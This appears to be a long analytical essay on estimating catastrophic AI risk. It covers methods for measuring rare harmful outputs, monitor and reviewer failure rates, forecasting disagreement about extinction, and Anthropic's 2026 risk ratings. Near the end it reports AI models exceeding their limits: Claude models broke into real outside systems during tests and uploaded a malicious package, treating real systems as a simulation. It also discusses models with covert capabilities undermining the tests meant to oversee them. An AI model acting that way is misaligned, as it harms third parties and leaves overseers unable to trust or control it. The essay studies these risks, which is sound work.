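Medical researchers face a milder version of this problem. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise clinical studies, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The rule of three deals only with the number of patients. Thoroughness corresponds to d, and every inference from an absence of bad signs depends on it, including the one in Anthropic's 2026 rating of catastrophic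 misalignment risk.

### Measuring rare outputs without waiting for them

Testers can avoid much of this problem because they do not have to wait for a rare output to appear. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one at random according to those probabilities. Anyone who can read the probabilities can calculate how likely a particular answer is, even if the model never gives it during testing, whereas aircraft software allows no comparable calculation.

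In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted failures in deployments much larger than their tests. For each query, they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. This probability is tiny for most queries, and most of the danger comes from the few queries where it is largest. They found that the largest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises, so they fitted a line to the ten highest values in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

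Suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the worst in a thousand has 10^−4. Testing ten times as many queries has cut the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10^−2.7, or 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 10^−1.8, or 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 queries in which nothing went wrong would thus have predicted serious trouble among 100,000.

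The forecasts were fairly accurate. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000 attempts to obtain dangerous chemical or biological information, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for a model and tested whether any would lead it to choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-copying actions in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler statistical method.

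The largest deployments in these experiments were a thousand times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. They acknowledge that real adversaries adapt, that users may use a model in new ways, and that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied how to measure a tiny probability of a harmful answer to a single query without drawing an enormous number of answers. They first showed that one answer can be misleading. The single most likely reply from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was harmful for only 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests. When they drew 10,000 replies to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

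Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect answers from this unsafe version, and correct for the alteration. If half the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original model, the original's probability of harm is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

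Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully, but for the worst of 25 paraphrases the chance was 19 percent. An estimate for one query is therefore a poor guide to another, although the researchers could predict the worst results in a large set of paraphrases from a random 30 percent of them.

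The method requires access to the model's internals and a judge that can recognise harm. Angell and colleagues used another language model as the judge, and note that a strong enough misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that escapes detection. The unsafe version must also misbehave in the ways the original might, and testers can only steer a model towards harms they have thought of.

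In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the probability that a model answers a prompt harmfully, rather than estimating that probability. They treat all possible answers as a tree that branches at every token, and search the branches that look most likely to turn harmful. They add up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers they find. The true probability of harm is at least this total, because the search covers only part of the tree and may miss other harmful answers.

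In one experiment, researchers asked the small model Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, but the search proved that, at one setting, the probability of a harmful answer was at least about 6 in 10 million. The upper bound still came from ordinary sampling and was about 5 percent, some 80,000 times higher. More samples would lower it, but only at roughly the rate given by the rule of three. So the new method can prove that a danger exists, but it doesn't reduce the number of clean samples needed to prove that the danger is small.

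All three methods look for a kind of failure that testers have already defined. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen. Ecologists face the same problem with undiscovered species. If testers keep finding new kinds of failure, many more probably remain, and if they see only familiar ones, few of the remaining kinds can be common.

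After every session, Li, Hays and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the probability that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. The bound remains valid however often a developer checks it, even if the developer stops testing once it is low enough. The researchers tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show with 95 percent confidence that the probability was below 10 percent.

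The method treats a misplaced file and a catastrophe alike, counting each as one kind of failure. Li, Hays and colleagues concede that no amount of sampling can limit the expected harm from unseen failures if an undetectably rare event could cause unlimited harm. Counting only people alive today sets a limit, but it is too high to be useful. A 10 percent chance of an unseen failure, multiplied by eight billion deaths, gives a limit of 800 million expected deaths per session.

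### From a dangerous output to extinction

These methods undermine any claim that rare behaviour is beyond measurement. What they measure, though, is the probability of an output or a choice, and an expected-harm score needs the probability of what follows. For small probabilities, the two are related by

p ≈ N × f × r

where N is the number of episodes in a year, f is the probability of a dangerous action in each, and r is the probability that such an action leads to extinction.

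Suppose N is a billion and good measurement puts f at 1 in a billion, so assessors expect one dangerous action a year. An assessor who thinks r is 1 in 1,000 gets a tail term of eight million deaths, while one who thinks r is 1 in a billion gets eight deaths. A tenfold error in f would matter little compared with this millionfold disagreement about r.

None of the four papers estimates r, and it would be hard to know where to start. r depends on whether anyone notices the action in time, how well other defences work, and whether a disaster that kills many people goes on to kill everyone. Even for ordinary crimes, Chen and colleagues had to infer the chance of success from the difficulty of the act, and for extinction there are no completed cases to learn from.

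Measuring f is still useful for comparing systems. If two systems handle the same number of episodes and have the same r, the ratio of their tail probabilities is the ratio of their values of f. A system that takes dangerous actions a hundred times as often then has a tail term a hundred times as large, and assessors can agree on this without agreeing on the chance of extinction. Assuming a shared r, like assuming a shared p, is easiest to defend for systems of similar ability.

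### Minor incidents as precursors

Minor incidents might provide some of the missing information about what follows a dangerous action. A precursor is an incident in which some but not all of the steps to a catastrophe occur, as when an AI agent exceeds its permissions and a monitor blocks it. Precursors are common enough that an assessor can count them and try to estimate the probability of a catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of its steps.

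Suppose an agent attempts something forbidden in 1 episode in 10,000, the monitor misses 1 attempt in 100, and a human reviewer also misses 1 in 100. If the two safeguards fail independently, a forbidden action succeeds in 1 episode in 100 million. An assessor can estimate this rate without running 100 million episodes, because each step is common enough to measure separately.

But safeguards seldom fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same program, in the hope that one version would catch another's errors. The combined programs were more reliable than single ones, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are difficult for every version. An action subtle enough to get past a monitor may likewise be subtle enough to get past a person. If the reviewer misses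 half of what the monitor misses, forbidden actions succeed in 1 episode in 2 million, fifty times as often as the first calculation suggested. To measure how often the reviewer misses such actions, the assessor would have to study ones that had already passed the monitor, and only one episode in a million contains one.

Precursors can also change the estimated probability that a system has a hidden disposition, and an incident provides much more information than its absence. Suppose an assessor thinks that 20 percent of systems with a dangerous disposition would show a certain warning sign during testing, compared with 1 percent of harmless systems. If the assessor's prior probability for the disposition is 1 percent, seeing the sign raises it to about 17 percent, while not seeing it lowers it only to about 0.8 percent. An incident can therefore substantially raise an optimist's estimate.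 The size of the change depends on the 20 percent and 1 percent figures, which are also judgements. An assessor who thinks harmless systems show the sign just as often as dangerous ones will not change their estimate at all.

Developers also try to fix whatever caused an incident, which changes what later incidents can show. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a military-style command and control system, in which programmers corrected faults as they appeared. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Each improvement in reliability therefore took proportionally more testing than the last, probably because programmers find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000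 years of running.

A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the corrected program needs a new clean run before anyone can trust it as much as the old one. Retraining an AI model to fix one fault may change its behaviour far beyond that fault, so the assessor has to judge how much of the earlier evidence still applies. A fall in minor incidents is good evidence that developers are removing the common faults, but it is little evidence about faults too rare to have caused an incident yet.

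## How widely assessors disagree about the chance of extinction

Testing leaves the probability of extinction largely open, so two assessors will publish similar scores only if they already held similar opinions about extinction. The argument's third premise is that assessors' opinions differ. The best evidence on this comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people make predictions, ran from June to October 2022.

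The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who had a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or risks to humanity in general. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

### Four months of argument

Participants first forecast alone and then joined teams, where they explained their reasoning, criticised each other's reasoning and revised their estimates. The organisers offered money for persuasive explanations. They could not reward accuracy about 2100 directly, so they also paid participants for predicting what the others would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring. The median estimates were as follows.

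| AI-caused extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The ratio between the median AI expert's estimate and the median superforecaster's is largest for the nearest date, 2030, which matters for an expected-harm score that covers a single year of use. If we spread the 2030 figures evenly over eight years and multiply by eight billion deaths, the tail term for AI as a whole is about 1,000 deaths a year using the median superforecaster's estimate and 200,000 using the median AI expert's.

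Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over months of discussion. They find this less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, with little risk of ever being embarrassed by a result, than if they were Bayesians patiently weighing evidence about the distant future. Consistent with the first explanation, the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

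Even perfect Bayesians can stay far apart, though, if they start with different priors and the arguments contain little evidence, so the lack of movement doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. The format may also have contributed to it. The discussion covered 59 questions, mostly in written comments, and some participants who responded to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) remembered it as slow and laborious. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

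The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42 percent of them, but only 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup, and many people in that movement worry about extinction from AI. A random sample of AI researchers might have given a median below 3 percent. That would narrow the gap between the two groups, but most of the disagreement is between members of the same group.

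### The spread within each group

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the quartiles of a forecasting tournament's estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance at 0.25 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 12 percent or more. Among superforecasters, a quarter put it at 1 percent or more, and a quarter gave figures too close to zero to see on the tournament's graph. Excluding answers of zero, the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest.

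A single eccentric answer can greatly widen the range of estimates, so it is better to ignore the extremes. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted 163 participants' forecasts of AI-caused extinction by 2100 into yearly probabilities. Seven were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. Among the rest, the 5th percentile was about 12 in a billion per year and the 95th was 0.59 percent, about 489,000 times as high. The corresponding tail terms are about 97 and 47 million expected deaths a year.

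An assessor who averages the forecasts to avoid taking sides still has to choose which kind of average to use. In Grilo's data, the ordinary mean is 0.12 percent a year, the median is 0.013 percent, and the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 0.0055 percent. The tail term is 9.6 million deaths a year with the ordinary mean and about 440,000 with the geometric mean.

Estimates vary widely partly because nothing obvious rules out very low answers. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, compares the question with guessing the population of Tanzania. Someone who has no idea can still rule out 20 billion people, and probably anything below 10,000, but a probability has no comparable lower limit. Many assessors also multiply the probabilities of several steps, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did, so modest disagreements compound.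 If two assessors differ by a factor of three on each of six steps, always in the same direction, their results differ by a factor of 729.

The tournament's participants made their last forecasts a month before the release of ChatGPT, but experts' estimates have not converged since. The paper *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, later revised) lists public estimates of p(doom), slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, from 0 percent (Yann LeCun) through about 50 percent (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100 percent (Eliezer Yudkowsky). These estimates are less comparable than the tournament's because people use the term for different outcomes and periods. On the prediction platform Metaculus, the mean estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 percent in March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points.

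Some of this disagreement may come from unequal knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Reading about those ideas may make people more worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about them, so we can't infer from the survey how far the experts' estimates would converge if all of them did the reading.

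### Percentages and odds

The wording of the question can affect estimates as much as the choice of respondents. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI, close to the experts' medians of 6 and 3 percent.

In a follow-up survey, the researchers gave people from the same sample examples of probabilities, most of them low, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them to fill in X in "1 in X". According to the passage of the original report that titotal quotes, the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for AI-caused extinction. These medians were lower than before by factors of 750,000 and 600,000 respectively. If we spread the AI figures evenly over the rest of the century, the tail term drops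 from about two million deaths a year to between three and four deaths a year.

The experiment changed both the answer format and the examples, so it can't separate their effects. titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, and points out that it can work in both directions. Lightning deaths may lower answers, but a request for a percentage may raise them, because people rarely use percentages for anything below 1 percent. At least one of the two sets of answers must be wrong by orders of magnitude, and the experiment doesn't show which.

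The superforecasters and experts did not take part in this experiment. An employee of the institute, commenting on its announcement, expected a weaker effect on them because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still change an answer by a factor of 600. The tournament's background material on AI may also have anchored their answers, because it listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5 percent.

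### Near-term accuracy

The tournament's results so far give an assessor no clear reason to adopt one group's estimate over the other's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and the difference was not statistically significant.

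The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 percent and experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent for the experts. This is a reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress, but predicting that speed is different from predicting extinction, and participants' near-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of extinction.

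Waiting will do little to resolve the disagreement. Suppose someone gives equal credence to the superforecasters' median and the experts' median. The chance that humanity survives past 2030 is 99.9999 percent on the superforecasters' median and 99.98 percent on the experts'. If humanity does survive past 2030, credence in the superforecasters' median should rise only from 50 percent to 50.005 percent. Survival to 2100 would raise it only to 50.7 percent.

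Narayanan and Kapoor use an example to show that judging forecasters by their record on other rare events would require a long record. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports it unless it is below 1 percent, in which case she says 1 percent. She therefore rates a one-in-a-million event 10,000 times too high. Yet if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred.

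Her minimum, ε (epsilon), is 0.01 here. The logarithmic score is a standard measure based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Under this score, her average loss is roughly ε on the affected events and roughly ε² over all events. Random variation in an average over N forecasts shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so it takes about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, to detect the loss. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it takes about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

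The logarithmic score does penalize estimates that are too low. The penalty is infinite when a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then happens, so the seven participants who answered zero were taking an unlimited risk. An unsure forecaster has good reason to report a high figure. Someone who thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 1 percent or one in a million does best by reporting the mean, about 0.5 percent, which is 5,000 times the lower figure.

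Reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted others' forecasts, are available much sooner than the outcomes, and those who scored well tended to give lower estimates of the chance of extinction. But the superforecasters' advantage on this measure came from predicting other superforecasters. They belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they may have known each other's opinions.

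### Whether such probabilities mean anything

The weakness of track records is part of Narayanan and Kapoor's broader case against using these estimates in public policy. They argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by counting similar past events, calculating from a reliable theory, or pointing to their own past accuracy, and that none of these works for extinction caused by AI.

Insurers can count accidents among similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by about 20 percent depending on which past data they use. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows how likely developers are to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Asteroid risk is easier to estimate because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics relates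 an asteroid's size to the damage it would do, so researchers can extrapolate to impacts that nobody has seen. No comparable theory covers technological progress and how governments will respond to it.

Extrapolation can go badly wrong even with plenty of data. In a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, the number of deaths follows a regular curve. By extending that curve to the whole human population, titotal gets a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years. A slight downward bend in the curve, too small to notice in the data, would make that chance a thousand or more times lower.

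Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were negligible, and to reject burdensome restrictions that only a high estimate could justify. They do not conclude that the risk is zero, but they suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

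Defenders of forecasting reply that everyone who takes a position on AI policy relies on some estimate of the risk, including people who call it negligible or predict that restrictions would increase it. They say a stated number is easier to criticise than a word like "negligible". They also argue that forecasts can be useful without a clear reference class. In December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 percent. They had raised it to 70 percent by 11 February 2022, when some commentators were still ruling out an invasion, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

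This is a good defence of stating probabilities, and such forecasts can show which events would change people's minds. But the invasion question had an answer within weeks, and forecasters could draw on troop movements and previous wars. An expected-harm score multiplies the estimated probability of extinction by eight billion, and the Ukraine example gives no reason to think forecasters can estimate that probability to within a factor of a thousand.

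### Simplicity as a neutral starting point

Since forecasters' opinions vary so much, an assessor might look for a prior that doesn't depend on opinion at all. The leading candidate is a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can describe. If the shortest program for a hypothesis has a length of K bits, its weight is

2^(−K)

A 20-bit hypothesis gets a weight of about one in a million. Some evidence suggests that machine-learning systems tend to learn simple functions, so we might use the same rule to estimate which goals a trained system will acquire.

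Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) needed such a prior in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In one of their models, training guarantees that an AI agent's values closely match human values in all but a small fraction of possible situations. They prove that, however strict this guarantee, some set of values satisfies it and still leads to catastrophe. The agent could agree with people almost everywhere but give its highest rating to the outcome they consider worst, and it would bring about that outcome if it became powerful enough.

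The proof shows that such values exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Calculating that likelihood would require a prior over the values an agent might acquire. Cross and colleagues consider a simplicity prior the natural choice, but point out that it can make the probability of a given set of values as large or as small as one likes. This is because the length of a program depends on which universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) runs it. A catastrophic goal might take 20 bits to describe on one machine, 1 bit on another that has the goal almost built in, and 50 bits on a third. Its weight would then be about one in a million, one half, and about one in a million billion, respectively.

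The mathematics behind this appears in an older paper, Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They start with any universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable hypothesis in a very broad class. They multiply all the weights by a small number, such as 0.01, and give the remaining 0.99 to a single hypothesis of their choice. The result is still a universal prior, because every hypothesis keeps some weight.

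In ordinary prediction, this freedom does limited harm. When the task is to predict a computable sequence, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors, and the data eventually correct poor initial weights. But a fixed number of bits can have a large effect here, since 30 extra bits reduce a weight by a factor of about a billion. Correcting the weights also requires evidence that favours one hypothesis over another.

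Leike and Hutter show how a belief can persist when that evidence never arrives. They give an idealised learning agent a "dogmatic prior", under which any departure from a certain policy probably leads to zero reward for ever. As long as the agent follows the policy, its observations are equally likely whether the belief is true or false, so it never becomes less confident and has no reason to experiment. Similarly, if no test can trigger a harmful disposition, test results can't change an assessor's confidence that it exists.

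Restricting the choice to "natural" machines is difficult. One could require that a short program on some standard machine be able to imitate the chosen one, but Leike points out in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that somebody then has to choose the standard machine. Cross and colleagues suggest that progress would require a stronger assumption about which machine a training process corresponds to. Experiments on what neural networks learn might support such an assumption, so the choice need not remain arbitrary. For now, though, assessors who adopt a simplicity prior to resolve their disagreement about probabilities would still have to agree on a machine.

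### From AI in general to one model

The tournament's forecasts cover every AI system that anyone might build before a given date, so an assessor using them to calculate one model's expected-harm score has to decide how much of the total risk to assign to that model. Suppose the assessor assigns a thousandth of the yearly risk to assistant X, which causes 40 deaths a year through ordinary harm. X then scores 40.1 at the 5th percentile of Grilo's data, about 1,070 at the median, and about 47,500 at the 95th percentile.

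The highest of these scores is about 1,200 times the lowest. The probabilities differ by a factor of 489,000, but the tail term at the low end is too small to affect the score much. The thousandth is an invented figure, and assessors may disagree about it as much as they do about the total. Someone who gives AI a 10 percent chance of causing extinction this century might think that all the danger comes from future systems and assign almost none of it to X. Opinions about a particular model could therefore vary more or less than those in the tournament, so the tournament supports the third premise only indirectly.

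Some of this disagreement seems to come from different expectations about how fast AI will progress, and evidence about that speed keeps arriving, so the disagreement doesn't make every estimate arbitrary. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the experts' from 2 percent to 6 percent. The gap between the groups narrowed from about ninefold to sixfold, though the comparison is rough because the two questions defined extinction slightly differently.

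Some assessors' estimates also contradict each other. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of extinction at one in a million, but would raise it to 1 in 1,000 after an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down a national power grid. The assessor also gives such an attack a 1 percent chance. The attack alone then contributes 1 percent of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the assessor's total. At least one of the three figures has to change. Checks like this can rule out inconsistent estimates, but an assessor who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 100,000 and another who puts it at 10 percent could both pass.

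## Anthropic's 2026 rating of catastrophic misalignment risk as a test case

While the forecasters considered AI as a whole, Anthropic assesses the catastrophic risk from its own models. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models as of 15 July, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations by these models, excluding any harm its safeguards prevent.

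The sum leaves out everyday failures such as wrong medical answers, so it has a tail term but no bulk term. "Catastrophic" here covers more than extinction, including actions that only make a later disaster more likely, such as tampering with the results of safety research.

Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes Anthropic's definition of a misaligned computation as one that could plausibly affect the model's output and that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave). The definition excludes honest mistakes. A misaligned computation need not be observable, so nobody can estimate the sum just by counting bad outputs.

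### The formula

At the top level, the sum has three parts:

R = R(covered) + R(uncovered) + R(engineered)

R is the total risk. R(covered) is the risk from misalignment that arose naturally in training and causes harm through one of eight pathways Anthropic describes. The pathways include undermining safety research, helping later misaligned models, operating outside the company's control, and interfering with other AI developers or governments. R(uncovered) is the risk from natural misalignment that causes harm in any other way. R(engineered) is the risk from misalignment that a person or an AI system created on purpose.

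Anthropic then splits the covered risk again:

R(covered) = R(known) + R(context-dependent) + R(pervasive)

Misalignment is known if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. The other two terms concern severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about, where "severe" means it could contribute to one of the eight pathways. Pervasive misalignment would affect a broad range of inputs, so it should show up in training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment would appear only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

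Each of these three terms is a product:

R(type) = P × H × U

P is the probability that this type of misalignment occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the fraction of that harm that Anthropic's safeguards would fail to prevent.

Anthropic does not publish numbers for these factors, so this example uses invented ones to show how they combine. H is a fraction of one full catastrophe, and the last column is in millionths of a catastrophe.

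| Type of misalignment | P | H | U | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50 |

The total is 56, and 89 percent of it comes from pervasive misalignment that nobody has observed. Doubling the harm from the known misalignment would raise the total by less than 2 percent. If a second assessor put the chance of pervasive misalignment at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would be 506, about nine times as high. The score therefore still depends on the assessor's prior even when it leaves out ordinary harm, because one unobserved catastrophic term can outweigh the others.

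Mowshowitz calls the decomposition an accounting identity, true by definition, but he doubts that it is useful because he does not know how anyone would measure the factors. That is a fair objection to treating the total as a measurement. But the decomposition makes disagreements easier to locate, because two assessors can compare their ratings factor by factor.

### What each rating rests on

Anthropic supports its ratings with eight numbered claims. Only the probability of known misalignment rests on observation alone.

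| Part of the sum | Rating | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Known: probability | High | Observation of actual examples |
| Known: harm | Low | Observation, plus judgement about what the models were trying to do |
| Known: fraction unprevented | Low | Tests of monitoring, plus judgement about how harm would unfold |
| Context-dependent: probability and harm together | Low | Inference from earlier models, plus judgement about what a catastrophe would require |
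| Context-dependent: fraction unprevented | Low | Tests of monitoring, plus judgement |
| Pervasive: probability | Very low | Inference from earlier models, training experiments and alignment tests |
| Pervasive: harm | No separate rating | None |
| Pervasive: fraction unprevented | Somewhat low | Judgement |
| Uncovered pathways | Low | Judgement that the list of pathways is good enough |
| Engineered misalignment | Low | Judgement about difficulty and motive |

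Anthropic gives its most elaborate support for its rating of the probability of pervasive misalignment, using four arguments. Two of them, experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of the current ones, each support a rating of "unlikely". The other two, experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to produce misaligned models and a review of how the company trained the current models, each support "somewhat unlikely". From all four together, Anthropic concludes that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely".

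Four moderate arguments make a weaker combined case if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10 percent probability that the model is misaligned, and each argument's evidence is five times as likely if the model is aligned as if it is misaligned. If the arguments are independent, the probability of misalignment falls to about 1 in 5,600. If a single blind spot would make all four look reassuring, they count as one argument, and the probability falls only to about 1 in 46.

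Anthropic's arguments all rely to some extent on the assumption that the company would have noticed serious misalignment. That assumption depends on its first claim, that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The evidence for it comes largely from tests, which a model with such capabilities could undermine.

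The same difficulty affects U for pervasive misalignment. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from it. Mowshowitz disagrees, because if such misalignment exists, it has already escaped detection, and safeguards that missed it are unlikely to have contained it. His objection follows from the formula, which defines U as the fraction of harm that would get through if the misalignment existed. The assessor therefore has to estimate U for a world in which the tests have already failed.

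Mowshowitz also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, because the context that triggers it might be a real opportunity for the model to gain something. Tests could miss such misalignment, as in the earlier power-grid example.

For pathways to catastrophe that the assessment doesn't cover, the rating depends on how well Anthropic's staff have imagined what could go wrong. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's answers to eight listed dangers provide little reassurance about others, because Anthropic prepared those answers with the eight in mind. The eight dangers would be a fairer sample if someone had drawn up the list after the safeguards were in place.

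### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's ratings had been stable for most of a year. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would take misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 gave almost the same rating, and the company's first *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk "very low". Anthropic raised its rating to "low" in August.

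The claims about covered risk led to a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had increased. It also cited recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason for the higher rating, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

On 30 July, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and in August it found a fourth. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests.

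The rating could have changed because Anthropic had become less confident in its own argument, or because the models' behaviour had provided evidence of greater danger. It could also have changed because the August report covers much more capable models than the February report. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rating also rose for Mythos 5. In June, Anthropic (2026) rated Mythos 5's alignment risk "very low" in its system card, the document that describes the model's capabilities and safety tests. The August rating also covers Model 2, but Model 2 is only slightly more capable than Mythos 5.

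Anthropic's wording favours the explanation based on confidence, since its claims had led to the lower rating and it then applied the increase as a precaution. The timing also supports this explanation. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It had already published the rating by 31 August, when its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and also to two alignment problems.

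But an expected-harm sum doesn't sharply separate lower confidence from higher risk. Suppose the assessor in the invented example still has a best guess of 1 in 1,000 for the chance of pervasive misalignment, but now allows a 10 percent chance that her whole argument is wrong, in which case the figure would be 1 in 20. Her average probability is then about 0.6 percent, and the total rises from 56 to about 300, although she has seen no new misbehaviour and hasn't changed her best guess.

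### The incidents as evidence

In September, Anthropic published a longer analysis of the incidents and withdrew its earlier interpretation, which had relied too heavily on the models' written reasoning. In that reasoning, the models often called the internet a simulation. The new analysis found that the models' reasoning was biased, because they explained away evidence that the systems were real, and that the models were reckless, tending to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked those systems, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

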